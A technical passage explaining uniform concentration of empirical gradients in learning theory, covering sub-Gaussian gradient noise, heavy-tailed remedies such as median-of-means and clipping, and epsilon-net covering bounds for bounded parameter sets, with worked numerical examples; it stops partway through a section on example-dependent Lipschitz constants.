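# Uniform concentration of empirical gradients over bounded parameter sets, and how epsilon-nets prove it

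## Empirical gradients, population gradients, and why the gap must be bounded everywhere at once

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, a vector θ of p numbers, until the model does well on a set of examples. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ handles the example z. Most training algorithms use the gradient of the loss, the vector of its p partial derivatives in θ. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so the algorithm steps the opposite way. The aim is a model that does well on new examples, but the gradient used in training is computed from a finite sample, so it is slightly wrong. Uniform concentration of gradients concerns the largest possible error over all the parameter vectors that training might reach.

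### Two risks and two gradients

Suppose the examples z₁, …, zₙ are independent and identically distributed: all of them come from the same probability distribution, and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. The *population risk* is the expected loss of θ on a fresh example from that distribution, and the *empirical risk* is the average loss of θ on the n training examples:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)],  R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ).

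Anyone with the data can compute R̂. Nobody can compute R, because nobody knows the distribution. If the loss is regular enough for differentiation and expectation to change places, the gradients are averages of the same kind:

∇R(θ) = E[∇ℓ(θ; z)],  ∇R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ).

The *gradient gap* at θ is the Euclidean norm ‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖, one number for each θ. The *uniform gradient gap* G is the largest of these numbers over a whole set of parameters, here the ball of all θ with norm at most r:

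G = sup ‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ over all θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ r.

The supremum, written "sup", can be read as a maximum. G is random because the sample is random, so a theorem about it has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, G is at most t", where t is the target size of the gap and δ is the failure probability.

### A parameter fixed in advance, and one that the data chose

If θ is fixed before the sample is drawn, the vectors ∇ℓ(θ; z₁), …, ∇ℓ(θ; zₙ) are independent with mean ∇R(θ), so their average converges to that mean by the law of large numbers. Concentration inequalities bound the probability of a given error at a finite sample size. For example, if the loss is between 0 and 1, the probability that the empirical risk differs from the population risk by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 examples and t = 0.02, this probability is less than one in a thousand.

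A trained θ does not meet the premise. Gradient descent starts from some θ₀, which the programmer can pick without looking at the data, so the argument covers the first gradient. But the next point, θ₁ = θ₀ − h∇R̂(θ₀) with step size h, depends on all n examples, so the per-example gradients at θ₁ are no longer independent draws with mean ∇R(θ₁).

*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives an example of how far training error can be from test error when the classifier depends on the training data. Points are drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1 and labelled −1 below one half and +1 above. A classifier memorises the label of every training point and answers +1 everywhere else. Its training error is zero, but it is wrong on half of all new points. For any single classifier chosen before seeing the data, the training error would have been an excellent estimate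 of the test error.

The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

- Pointwise: for every θ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap at θ is at most t.
- Uniform: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most t for every θ.

Each θ has its own set of unlucky samples, on which its gap is large. A pointwise bound limits the probability of each set but not how the sets overlap. For example, suppose 100 parameter vectors are each unlucky on 1% of samples, and no two of the unlucky sets overlap. The pointwise bound holds for each vector at δ = 0.01, but every sample is unlucky for exactly one vector, so a training rule that picks that vector always ends up with a large gap.

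### Estimating a mean, where uniformity is free

A simple training problem has the loss ℓ(θ; z) = ½‖θ − z‖², where z is Gaussian in p dimensions with unknown mean m and identity covariance. The per-example gradient is θ − z, so ∇R(θ) = θ − m and ∇R̂(θ) = θ − z̄, where z̄ is the sample mean. The empirical gradient is zero at θ = z̄, and gradient descent with step size 1 reaches that point in one step from any starting point.

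At the trained parameter z̄, the empirical gradient is exactly zero. The population gradient there is z̄ − m, a Gaussian vector whose p coordinates each have variance 1/n, so its norm is close to √(p/n). For p = 100 and n = 10,000, the norm is about 0.1 and rarely falls outside the range 0.085 to 0.115. An optimiser can therefore converge exactly on the training loss at a point where the population gradient is not zero. The average training loss at z̄ is about 49.995, while the expected loss on a fresh example is about 50.005. The one-dimensional case is a standard example in generalization theory; *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023), for instance, uses it to compare bounds with an exact answer.

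At any θ, the gap is ‖(θ − z̄) − (θ − m)‖ = ‖z̄ − m‖. It is the same at every θ because the noise in the per-example gradient, m − z, does not depend on θ. A pointwise bound at any one θ is therefore already a uniform bound, and it holds at z̄ even though z̄ depends on the data.

### A loss whose noise moves with θ

Most losses are not like that. For a model that depends on the features x only through the product θ·x, with loss ℓ(θ·x), the per-example gradient is x·ℓ′(θ·x), so the weight on each example, ℓ′(θ·x), changes with θ. *Some compact notations for concentration inequalities and user-friendly results* (2019) treats gradients of this form.

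Let ℓ(u) = −½u² and restrict θ to the unit ball, r = 1. Minimising the average loss then means finding the direction along which the data vary most, which is principal component analysis. Suppose the data are pure noise, with x Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance, so that all directions are equally good in the population. Let Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ and let I be the identity matrix. Then ∇R(θ) = −θ and ∇R̂(θ) = −Σ̂θ, so the gap at θ is ‖(Σ̂ − I)θ‖.

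This gap does depend on θ. It grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, which is one reason to confine θ to a bounded set. At a unit vector picked in advance, its typical size is √((p+1)/n), about 0.1 with the same p and n as before. Training, however, returns the eigenvector of Σ̂ with the largest eigenvalue. By random matrix theory that eigenvalue is near (1 + √(p/n))² = 1.21, so the gap at the trained parameter is about 0.2. Almost no sample of this size has a larger gap anywhere in the ball. Training has selected the unit vector where the empirical gradient is least accurate, and the pointwise figure understates the gap there by a factor of two. The roughly 20% more variance than average that this direction appears to carry is an artefact of the sample.

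A factor of two is tolerable, but the pointwise statement does not guarantee that the factor stays that small. Let θ be a single number and let the loss be sin(kθz)/(kz), with z uniform between 1 and 2 and k a large constant. The derivative in θ is cos(kθz), which is always between −1 and 1, so at any fixed θ the gap averages at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. By a theorem of Dirichlet, for any sample there is a whole number q from 1 to 100ⁿ such that every product q·zᵢ lies within 0.01 of a whole number. At θ = 2πq/k, all n cosines exceed 0.998, so the empirical derivative is almost 1. The population derivative there is exactly 0 because it averages the cosine over q full periods. If k is large enough for every such θ to fall inside the parameter set, G exceeds 0.998 on every sample. This requires an absurdly large k, at least 2π·100ⁿ/r, but the example has only one parameter, a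 bounded parameter set and bounded noise. It has no useful limit on how fast the gradient can change with θ.

### What a uniform bound delivers, and what it takes

For a trained parameter θ̂, the triangle inequality gives

‖∇R(θ̂)‖ ≤ ‖∇R̂(θ̂)‖ + ‖∇R̂(θ̂) − ∇R(θ̂)‖ ≤ ‖∇R̂(θ̂)‖ + G.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, split the population gradient at a learned parameter this way. The left side cannot be measured, but the optimiser can measure the first term on the right. A bound on G therefore turns a measurement on the training set into a guarantee about the distribution, for every θ in the ball on the same event. The guarantee holds whichever algorithm produced θ̂, however many restarts it used, whenever it stopped, and even if somebody chose θ̂ by comparing fifty candidates on the same data. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients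 for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, aim for this guarantee, in which the population gradient is no larger than the empirical one plus a small constant, simultaneously for all parameters. Whether a small population gradient means a good model depends on the shape of R.

The standard proof needs three ingredients.

The usual condition is that the noise in the per-example gradients is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ, meaning that in every direction its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. At a fixed θ, the probability of a large gap between the empirical and population gradients then falls exponentially in n.

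The ball contains infinitely many parameters, so summing the failure probabilities over all of them gives no useful bound. The proof replaces the ball with an ε-net, a finite set of points such that every θ in the ball lies within distance ε of one of them. It then bounds the gap at all the net points at once.

If each per-example gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved in θ, then moving from θ to the nearest net point changes the empirical and population gradients by at most Lε each. The gap between them is therefore at most 2Lε larger at θ than at the net point.

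Foster and colleagues note that a net of this kind has on the order of (1/ε)ᵖ points and that the method gives an expected G of order √(p/n). The net can be this large because only the logarithm of the number of points enters the bound. The method fails for the cosine example because L there is 2k. The spacing has to shrink in proportion to 1/k, so the number of net points grows to the order of 100ⁿ. Its logarithm is then proportional to n, so the bound does not shrink as the amount of data increases.

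A bound on G controls the gap at θ̂, but there are other ways to do so. One is algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model's gradients change when one training example is swapped for another. If they change very little, the gap at θ̂ is small even if it is large elsewhere in the ball. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove sharp bounds of this type for bounded gradients. Stability has to be proved for each algorithm, whereas a bound on G applies to any algorithm.

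### From frequencies to risks to gradients

Laws of large numbers that hold for many quantities at once were studied long before they were applied to gradients. By Bernoulli's theorem, the frequency of a single event in repeated trials converges to its probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked when the frequencies in one sample are close to the probabilities for every event in a class. They had drafted the results in 1966 and announced them in 1968. They showed that, for a sample of size n at least 2/t², the probability that some event's frequency differs from its probability by more than t is at most 4·m(2n)·exp(−nt²/8). Here m(2n) is the largest number of different subsets that the class can pick out of 2n sample points. If m grows like a power of n, the bound goes to zero as n grows, so convergence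 is uniform. If the class can pick out every subset, as with the memorising classifier, m(2n) is 2²ⁿ and the bound is useless.

Learning theory extended the result from events to risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that uniform convergence of the risk is both necessary and sufficient for the consistency of empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the model with the lowest training loss.

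That theory assumes we can find the model with the lowest training loss. When the loss is not convex, as in neural networks, gradient methods are generally guaranteed to find only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero or nearly so. Knowing that the risks are close doesn't help there, because two functions can be close in value while their slopes differ greatly. For example, adding 0.01·sin(10,000·θ) to a function of one variable never changes its value by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by as much as 100 and can create thousands of new stationary points.

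In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2017, first released in 2016), Mei, Bai and Montanari observed that uniform convergence of the risk does not rule out spurious local minima in the empirical risk. They therefore proved uniform convergence for the gradient and the Hessian. Under general conditions on the loss, their bound on G is of order τ√(p·log n / n).

Stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with random objectives, had relied on uniform laws for gradients for years before Mei and colleagues studied them. Tian and Royset (2025), in *Failure of uniform laws of large numbers for subdifferentials and beyond*, describe the smooth case as well understood. For functions with kinks, where a set of slopes replaces the gradient, Shapiro and Xu (2005) had already proved a uniform law for random set-valued mappings in *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers for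 Set-Valued Mappings and Subdifferentials*. They used it to show that the stationary points of sample averages are consistent. These are limit theorems, in which the sample size goes to infinity. Mei and colleagues added a bound at finite n for a broad class of non-convex losses, with the dimension p and the failure probability δ explicit in it.

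## Sub-Gaussian gradient noise and the error at one fixed parameter

A finite-sample bound on G starts with the gap at a single θ chosen independently of the data. Let ξ = ∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇R(θ) be the gradient noise of one example. The gap is the length of the average of n independent copies of ξ, each with mean zero. The gap's size depends on how often a single example has an extreme gradient, which the sub-Gaussian condition limits.

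### The definition, and what averaging does to it

A random variable X with mean zero is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter τ if

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²τ²/2) for every real λ.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (Rigollet and Hütter, 2023) uses this definition. The left side, as a function of λ, is the moment generating function of X. A mean-zero Gaussian with standard deviation τ gives equality, so the condition requires the moment generating function of X to be at most that of this Gaussian.

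A bound on the tails follows from Markov's inequality. For λ > 0, the event X ≥ s is the same as the event exp(λX) ≥ exp(λs), so

P(X ≥ s) ≤ exp(−λs)·E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²τ²/2 − λs).

The right side is smallest at λ = s/τ², which gives P(X ≥ s) ≤ exp(−s²/(2τ²)).

Every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian, but τ can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose a gradient coordinate equals 1 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.01, but its smallest valid τ (after subtracting the mean) is about 0.23.

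A random vector is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ if its projection onto every unit vector is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ. Mei and colleagues assume this for the gradient noise, with the same τ at every θ in the ball.

Now fix θ and v. The projections ⟨v, ξᵢ⟩ are independent, so the moment generating function of their average is a product:

E[exp((λ/n) Σᵢ ⟨v, ξᵢ⟩)] = ∏ᵢ E[exp((λ/n)⟨v, ξᵢ⟩)] ≤ exp(λ²τ²/(2n)).

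This is the definition with τ/√n in place of τ, so the projection of the average on v exceeds s with probability at most exp(−ns²/(2τ²)). θ must not depend on the data because the product step needs independence.

### From one direction to the length of the vector

The length of a vector is its largest projection on a unit vector. There are infinitely many unit vectors, so the proof uses a finite set of them, chosen so that the length of any vector is at most twice its largest projection on a member of the set.

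Suppose we choose as many points as possible in the p-dimensional unit ball so that any two are more than 1/2 apart. Every point of the ball is then within 1/2 of a chosen one, because otherwise we could add it to the set. The balls of radius 1/4 around the chosen points do not overlap, and they fit inside a ball of radius 5/4. Comparing volumes, there are at most (5/4)ᵖ/(1/4)ᵖ = 5ᵖ points. Mei and colleagues use the looser bound 6ᵖ, as does the rest of this derivation.

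Let a be any nonzero vector and u = a/‖a‖ its direction. Some v in the net lies within 1/2 of u, so

‖a‖ = ⟨u, a⟩ = ⟨v, a⟩ + ⟨u − v, a⟩ ≤ ⟨v, a⟩ + ‖a‖/2,

and therefore ‖a‖ ≤ 2⟨v, a⟩. If the gap is at least t, the noise average has a projection of at least t/2 on some point of the net. Adding up the probabilities over the net gives

P(gap at θ ≥ t) ≤ 6ᵖ·exp(−n(t/2)²/(2τ²)) = 6ᵖ·exp(−nt²/(8τ²)).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for t, with probability at least 1 − δ,

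gap at θ ≤ τ·√(8(p log 6 + log(1/δ))/n),

where log is the natural logarithm. The failure probability is cheap. With p = 100, the term p log 6 is about 179, and making δ a million times smaller adds only 14 to it. This is what makes it possible to demand the bound at an enormous number of parameter vectors at once.

The constant in the formula is loose. In the Gaussian mean example of the previous section, with τ = 1, p = 100 and n = 10,000, the formula gives 0.38 at δ = 0.01, while the true gap exceeds 0.117 in only 1% of samples.

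Liu, Power and Chen (2025), in *A New Proof of Sub-Gaussian Norm Concentration Inequality*, get a better constant without a net. They average exp(λ⟨v, X⟩) over all unit vectors v. The expectation for each v is at most exp(λ²τ²/2), so the expectation of the average is too. By symmetry, the average depends only on the length of X, and they show that it grows almost as fast as exp(λ‖X‖). Markov's inequality then bounds the length directly. For the gradient gap this gives τ(√p + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√n, or 0.13 in the example. An older bound by Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, is slightly sharper, at 0.123. All of these bounds are of order √(p/n), so using a net worsens only the constant.

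### Losses that meet the condition, and one that does not

Take classification with labels y equal to 0 or 1, a smooth increasing function φ with values between 0 and 1, and the loss (y − φ(θ·x))². The gradient is

−2(y − φ(θ·x))·φ′(θ·x)·x,

a number times the feature vector. If φ′ is bounded, so is the number. Mei and colleagues prove that multiplying a mean-zero sub-Gaussian variable by a factor between −1 and 1 gives another sub-Gaussian variable, once its mean is subtracted, with a parameter at most 8 times larger. The factor may depend on the variable, as it does here. The dependence rules out a direct calculation of the moment generating function, so their proof compares moments, which the factor can only shrink. For the logistic function φ′ is at most 1/4, so the number is at most 1/2 in size and τ is at most 4 times the parameter of the features, at every θ.

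Robust regression works the same way. The loss is ρ(y − θ·x), where ρ has a bounded derivative, and the gradient is −ρ′(y − θ·x)·x. One choice is Tukey's bisquare loss, which is 1 − (1 − (u/c)²)³ for |u| ≤ c and 1 beyond. Its derivative is at most about 1.72/c in absolute value and is zero for |u| > c, so an outlier adds nothing to the gradient. The features need light tails, but the noise in the labels can have any distribution, even one without a mean.

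The ordinary squared loss ½(y − θ·x)² fails. Suppose y = θ₀·x + w, with x standard Gaussian and w independent noise. The gradient is

(x·(θ − θ₀))x − wx.

Along the unit vector u from θ₀ to θ, the gradient contains the term ‖θ − θ₀‖·(u·x)². The square of a standard Gaussian has an infinite moment generating function for every λ ≥ 1/2, so the gradient noise is not sub-Gaussian for any τ. The square exceeds 30 with probability around 4 in 100 million, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would do so with probability about 10⁻⁹³. The principal component example in the previous section also fails, because its gradient, −(θ·x)x, is quadratic in x. Sattar and Oymak (2020) object in *Non-asymptotic and Accurate Learning of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that even plain linear regression violates the assumption of Mei and colleagues.

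### Sub-exponential noise and Bernstein's inequality

A variable X is *sub-exponential* with scale K if (E|X|ᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ K·k for every k ≥ 1. For a sub-Gaussian variable, this quantity is at most of order √k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the k-th moment of a product XY is at most the square root of the product of the 2k-th moments of X and Y. If X and Y are both sub-Gaussian, taking k-th roots gives a bound of order √k · √k = k, so XY is sub-exponential. The gradient of the squared loss is therefore sub-exponential when the features and the label noise are Gaussian. *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities* (Maurer and Pontil, 2021) lists the exponential, chi-squared and Poisson distributions as other sub-exponential examples.

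For sub-exponential variables, Bernstein's inequality takes the place of the Gaussian tail. The average of n independent, mean-zero copies exceeds s with probability at most

exp(−c·n·min(s²/K², s/K)),

where c is a universal constant. For s below K, the exponent is quadratic, as in the sub-Gaussian case. For larger s it is only linear, because a single extreme example can then produce the whole deviation.

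The direction net works as before, with t/2 in place of s:

P(gap at θ ≥ t) ≤ 6ᵖ·exp(−c·n·min(t²/(4K²), t/(2K))).

Let A = (p log 6 + log(1/δ))/(cn). With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most 2K·max(√A, A). Once n exceeds a large enough constant multiple of p + log(1/δ), A is below 1 and the bound is again of order √(p/n). With fewer examples the bound grows like p/n, but it then exceeds 2K and is of little use. Replacing sub-Gaussian noise with sub-exponential noise therefore changes the bound by a constant factor and requires a minimum sample size.

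Sattar and Oymak also let the scale vary with θ. They assume it is at most σ₀ + K‖θ − θ*‖, where θ* minimises the population risk, and prove a gap of order (σ₀ + K‖θ − θ*‖)·√(p/n), up to a logarithmic factor, at every θ in a ball around θ*. In linear regression σ₀ is proportional to the noise in the labels, so the gap near θ* is small when that noise is small. A bound with a single τ for the whole ball doesn't show this, because τ must be large enough for the worst point in the ball.

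### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

"Sub-Gaussian gradients" can mean that the projections of the noise are sub-Gaussian or that its length is. Many papers instead assume that the length is bounded. These conditions lead to different errors at a fixed θ.

| Condition on the noise ξ | Length of ξ | Gap at a fixed θ, with probability 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| Every projection is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ | up to about τ√p | τ(√p + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√n |
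| The length is sub-Gaussian: P(‖ξ‖ ≥ s) ≤ 2·exp(−s²/(2κ²)) | about κ or less | a constant times κ√(log(1/δ)/n) |
| The length is at most M, always | at most M | M√(2 log(2/δ)/n) |

The √p in the first row is necessary. If a vector's coordinates are independent and sub-Gaussian with variance 1, its length stays within a constant of √p with high probability, as Vershynin proves in the second edition of *High-Dimensional Probability*.

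The other two rows contain no p. Independent mean-zero vectors are uncorrelated, so the expected squared length of their average is E‖ξ‖²/n in any dimension. Bounds with exponentially small failure probabilities are harder to prove. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) traces sharp bounds of this kind to Pinelis (1994). *On Azuma-type inequalities for Banach space-valued martingales* (Luo, 2019) gives a short proof of the bounded case, which implies the last row of the table.

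The condition in the middle row comes from *A Short Note on Concentration Inequalities for Random Vectors with SubGaussian Norm* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019). Their bound has log(2p/δ) where the table has log(1/δ), and they left open whether the log p could be removed. It can for independent examples, since Maurer and Pontil prove a bound without p that needs only a sub-exponential length, provided n ≥ log(1/δ) and δ ≤ 1/2. For martingales, which are sums whose next term has mean zero given the past, *A note on concentration inequality for vector-valued martingales with weak exponential-type tails* (2018) had already proved a bound that depends only on the tails of the terms' lengths.

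Jin and colleagues also show that, up to constants, a length bounded by M implies a sub-Gaussian length with κ = M, which implies sub-Gaussian projections with τ = κ. Conversely, sub-Gaussian projections guarantee a sub-Gaussian length only with κ of order τ√p.

The choice of condition matters most when the noise vector is short but the model has many parameters. Suppose the noise always has length at most 1, and take n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. The bounded-length formula gives 0.033 for any p. The projection formula with τ = 1 gives 0.13 for p = 100 and about 10 for p = 1,000,000.

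If the noise is spread evenly over all coordinates, however, κ is of order √p, and the formula without p is worse because it multiplies p by log(1/δ), while the projection formula adds them. The difference grows when the proof takes a union bound over a net of parameter vectors, because log(1/δ) then becomes proportional to p. With κ of order √p, the result is of order p/√n instead of √(p/n). Because the union bound makes log(1/δ) proportional to p, a gap free of p at one θ does not make G free of p.

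### Sampling noise and minibatch noise

In papers on stochastic optimisation, "gradient noise" usually means *minibatch noise*, the difference between ∇R̂(θ) and the gradient on the small random batch of training examples that stochastic gradient descent uses for each step. The gap concerns *sampling noise*, the difference between ∇R̂(θ) and ∇R(θ).

Each training step draws a fresh minibatch, so given the training set and the current θ, the batch gradient has mean ∇R̂(θ), even if θ depends on all earlier batches. Martingale inequalities can therefore control minibatch noise along the path of training without a uniform bound. Larger batches or smaller steps reduce its effect, and using the whole training set removes it. Sampling noise, by contrast, is fixed once the data are collected, so further training does not average it out.

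In the Gaussian mean example, the noise in a minibatch of 100 examples has length about 1, ten times the gap. With suitably shrinking steps, the algorithm still converges to the sample mean, where the population gradient has length 0.1. The distinction disappears only if the algorithm uses each example once, because every batch is then a new sample from the population and its noise is the difference between its gradient and ∇R.

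### When the tails are heavier

If we know only that the squared length of a gradient has a finite mean, S² = E‖∇ℓ(θ; z)‖², Chebyshev's inequality gives P(gap at θ ≥ t) ≤ S²/(nt²), so the error at confidence 1 − δ is at most S/√(nδ). At δ = 10⁻⁶ this bound is 1,000·S/√n, whereas lighter tails would replace the 1,000 with a small multiple of √(log(1/δ)). The bound is still useful at one θ but not over a net, because a union bound over N net points requires n to grow in proportion to N, and N is exponential in p.

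The remedy is to replace the plain average with the *median-of-means*, which splits the n examples into k equal blocks, averages within each block and takes the median of the k averages. If the noise in a given direction has variance at most s², then by Chebyshev's inequality each block average in that direction is off by more than 2s√(k/n) with probability at most 1/4. The median is off by that much only if at least half the blocks are, which by Hoeffding's inequality has probability at most exp(−k/8). With k = 8·log(1/δ) blocks, the error is therefore at most 2s√(8 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, which matches the rate for sub-Gaussian data up to a constant.

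The direction net extends this to vectors. We use k = 8(p log 6 + log(1/δ)) blocks and compute the median-of-means estimate for each of the 6ᵖ directions. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are within 2s√(k/n) of the true projections of ∇R(θ). Any vector g whose projections are all within 2s√(k/n) of the estimates then differs from ∇R(θ) by at most 4s√(k/n) in every net direction, so its distance from ∇R(θ) is at most 8s√(k/n). This is 8 times the bound for sub-Gaussian noise with τ = s, but it only requires finite variance. The procedure searches over 6ᵖ directions, so it proves that the rate is attainable but is not a practical algorithm. Faster versions take the median of each coordinate, or the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages.

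In distributed training, the same idea is called *robust aggregation*. Each machine's gradient is one block, and the server combines the gradients with some kind of median instead of a mean, which also protects against a minority of faulty machines.

*Truncation*, or clipping, shortens every per-example gradient longer than M to length M before averaging. This introduces a bias of at most S²/M, but the clipped gradients are bounded, so a Bernstein-type inequality for vectors limits the random error to order S√(log(1/δ)/n) + M·log(1/δ)/n. Choosing M = S√(n/log(1/δ)) makes the total error of order S√(log(1/δ)/n), with no separate factor of p. *High-probability Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2021) derives a suitable vector inequality from the one-dimensional case. S is unknown in practice, so bounds that estimate the variance from the data are helpful. Martinez-Taboada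 and Ramdas (2026) have proved such bounds for vector-valued martingales.

Median-of-means cannot achieve sub-Gaussian error at every confidence level, because the number of blocks depends on δ and cannot exceed n. Vershynin shows that no estimator of a mean can do so for all distributions with finite variance. A robust estimate is also not, in general, the gradient of the training loss R̂, so a bound on its error covers an optimiser that follows the robust estimate but not one that minimises R̂.

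Experiments on neural networks have given conflicting results on how heavy the tails are. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, fitted distributions with infinite variance to the noise in several image classifiers. Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, found that the noise looked Gaussian early in training for batches of 256 or more. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2020), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, found heavy tails when training the language model BERT but not when training an image classifier on ImageNet.

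All three measured minibatch noise, which is only indirect evidence about τ. Averaging over a batch hides the tails of individual gradients. A finite training set also has a largest gradient, so resampling from it cannot show how extreme the gradients of unseen examples may be.

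## Covering a bounded parameter set, and what smoothness adds

The bound for one fixed θ applies at each point of an ε-net. The number of points the net needs depends on the shape and size of the parameter set, and the points must be closer together when the gradients change faster with θ.

### Nets, coverings and packings

Let K be a set of parameter vectors. An *ε-net* of K is a finite set of points of K such that every θ in K lies within distance ε of at least one of them. The *covering number* N(K, ε) is the size of the smallest ε-net. A set is *ε-separated* if every two distinct points in it are more than ε apart, and the *packing number* P(K, ε) is the size of the largest ε-separated subset of K.

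The union bound needs covering numbers, but packing numbers are easier to bound from above. The two are related by

P(K, 2ε) ≤ N(K, ε) ≤ P(K, ε).

The right-hand inequality holds because the largest ε-separated subset of K is an ε-net, for the same reason as with the direction net in the previous section. The left-hand inequality holds because two points more than 2ε apart cannot lie in the same ball of radius ε, so each point of a 2ε-separated set needs a different ball.

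The definition requires the net points to lie in K, which we need because the noise condition holds only for θ in the parameter set. The textbook chapter *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* also considers coverings whose centres may lie outside K. If K is convex and closed, as a closed ball is, we can replace each outside centre with the nearest point of K without increasing its distance to any point of K, so the number of points needed stays the same.

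### Counting by volume

Now let K be the ball of radius r in p dimensions, and take a largest ε-separated subset with M points. The volume comparison that gave the direction net, with r = 1 and ε = 1/2, works for any r and ε. Here M separate balls of radius ε/2 fit inside a ball of radius r + ε/2, so M·(ε/2)ᵖ ≤ (r + ε/2)ᵖ. Hence

N(K, ε) ≤ M ≤ (1 + 2r/ε)ᵖ,

and this is at most (3r/ε)ᵖ when ε ≤ r. The argument never needs the volume of the unit ball, which cancels. *The minimax risk of truncated series estimators for symmetric convex polytopes* (2012) proves the second form by choosing points one at a time, each more than ε from all the earlier ones, until no room is left.

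Volume also gives a lower bound. If N balls of radius ε cover the ball of radius r, their total volume is at least the volume of that ball, so N·εᵖ ≥ rᵖ and N(K, ε) ≥ (r/ε)ᵖ.

For p = 2, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bounds on the covering number are 100 and 21² = 441. The covering number is nearer the lower bound, because a honeycomb of hexagons that each fit in a disc of radius 0.1 covers the unit disc with at most 174 cells.

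With the same r and ε, the count explodes as p grows:

| Dimension p | Net size at least | Net size at most | Natural logarithm of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 441 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 30 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹³² | 304 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹³²² | 3,045 |

The logarithm is p·log 21, or about 3.04 per parameter. That is 4.4 bits per parameter, enough to write down each coordinate to a fixed precision. Making ε ten times smaller adds only about 2.3p to the logarithm.

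The proof only needs the net to exist, but one explicit net consists of all points of the ball whose coordinates are integer multiples of ε/√p. Rounding each coordinate of θ towards zero gives a grid point that is still in the ball and at most ε away. *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* gives this construction for r = 1, with at most (C/ε)ᵖ points for a constant C.

The upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of at least 2ᵖ, mostly because the upper bound is loose. *Upper bounds for covering sets in $\ell_p^n$ by $\ell_p$-balls of prescribed diameter* (2026) removes much of the excess by placing balls at random. To cover a ball of radius r, the method starts with a very fine net of spacing η, then draws balls of radius q = ε − η with centres uniform in the ball of radius r + q. Each random ball covers a given point with probability (q/(r + q))ᵖ. By a union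 bound over the net, slightly more than (1 + r/q)ᵖ·p·log(1 + 2r/η) random balls can cover all the net's points, and enlarging their radius to ε then covers the whole ball of radius r. For p = 100 and η = 0.001, the logarithm of the count falls from 304 to 247, compared with a lower bound of 230.

Balls that cover a region must overlap, so some waste is unavoidable. *Covering large-dimensional Euclidean spaces by random translates of a given convex body* (Bukh, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites the best known bounds on the average number of balls over a point when equal balls cover the whole space. In high dimension, the smallest possible average is between about 0.22p and ½·p·log p, and its exact size is a major open problem. The overlap hardly affects gradient bounds, because a factor of p log p in the number of balls adds only about log p to its logarithm, which is already proportional to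 p.

### What smoothness adds

A bound at every net point does not by itself limit the gap at the points in between. A loss is *smooth* with constant L if, for every example z and all θ and θ′ in the ball,

‖∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇ℓ(θ′; z)‖ ≤ L·‖θ − θ′‖.

For a twice-differentiable loss, this means that the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, lie between −L and L. The length of an average is at most the average length, so the same constant works for both gradients:

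‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R̂(θ′)‖ ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ) − ∇ℓ(θ′; zᵢ)‖ ≤ L·‖θ − θ′‖,

‖∇R(θ) − ∇R(θ′)‖ ≤ E‖∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇ℓ(θ′; z)‖ ≤ L·‖θ − θ′‖.

If θ′ is the net point nearest to θ, the empirical and population gradients each change by at most Lε between θ and θ′, so the gap at θ is at most the gap at θ′ plus 2Lε. This bound holds for every possible sample.

We can make 2Lε as small as we like by choosing ε in proportion to 1/L, so L enters the final bound only through a logarithm. Doubling L adds at most p·log 2, about 0.7p, to the logarithm of the net size.

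The estimate 2Lε is often pessimistic, because the empirical and population gradients mostly change together as θ varies. In the Gaussian mean example, L is 1, but the gap between the two gradients is the same at every θ.

### A Lipschitz constant that depends on the example

Few losses on unbounded data have a single L that holds for every data point. In the classification example, the gradient is x multiplied by a function of θ·x, so it can change at a rate proportional to ‖x‖² as θ changes. With 100 standard Gaussian features, ‖x‖² averages 100 and has no upper limit.

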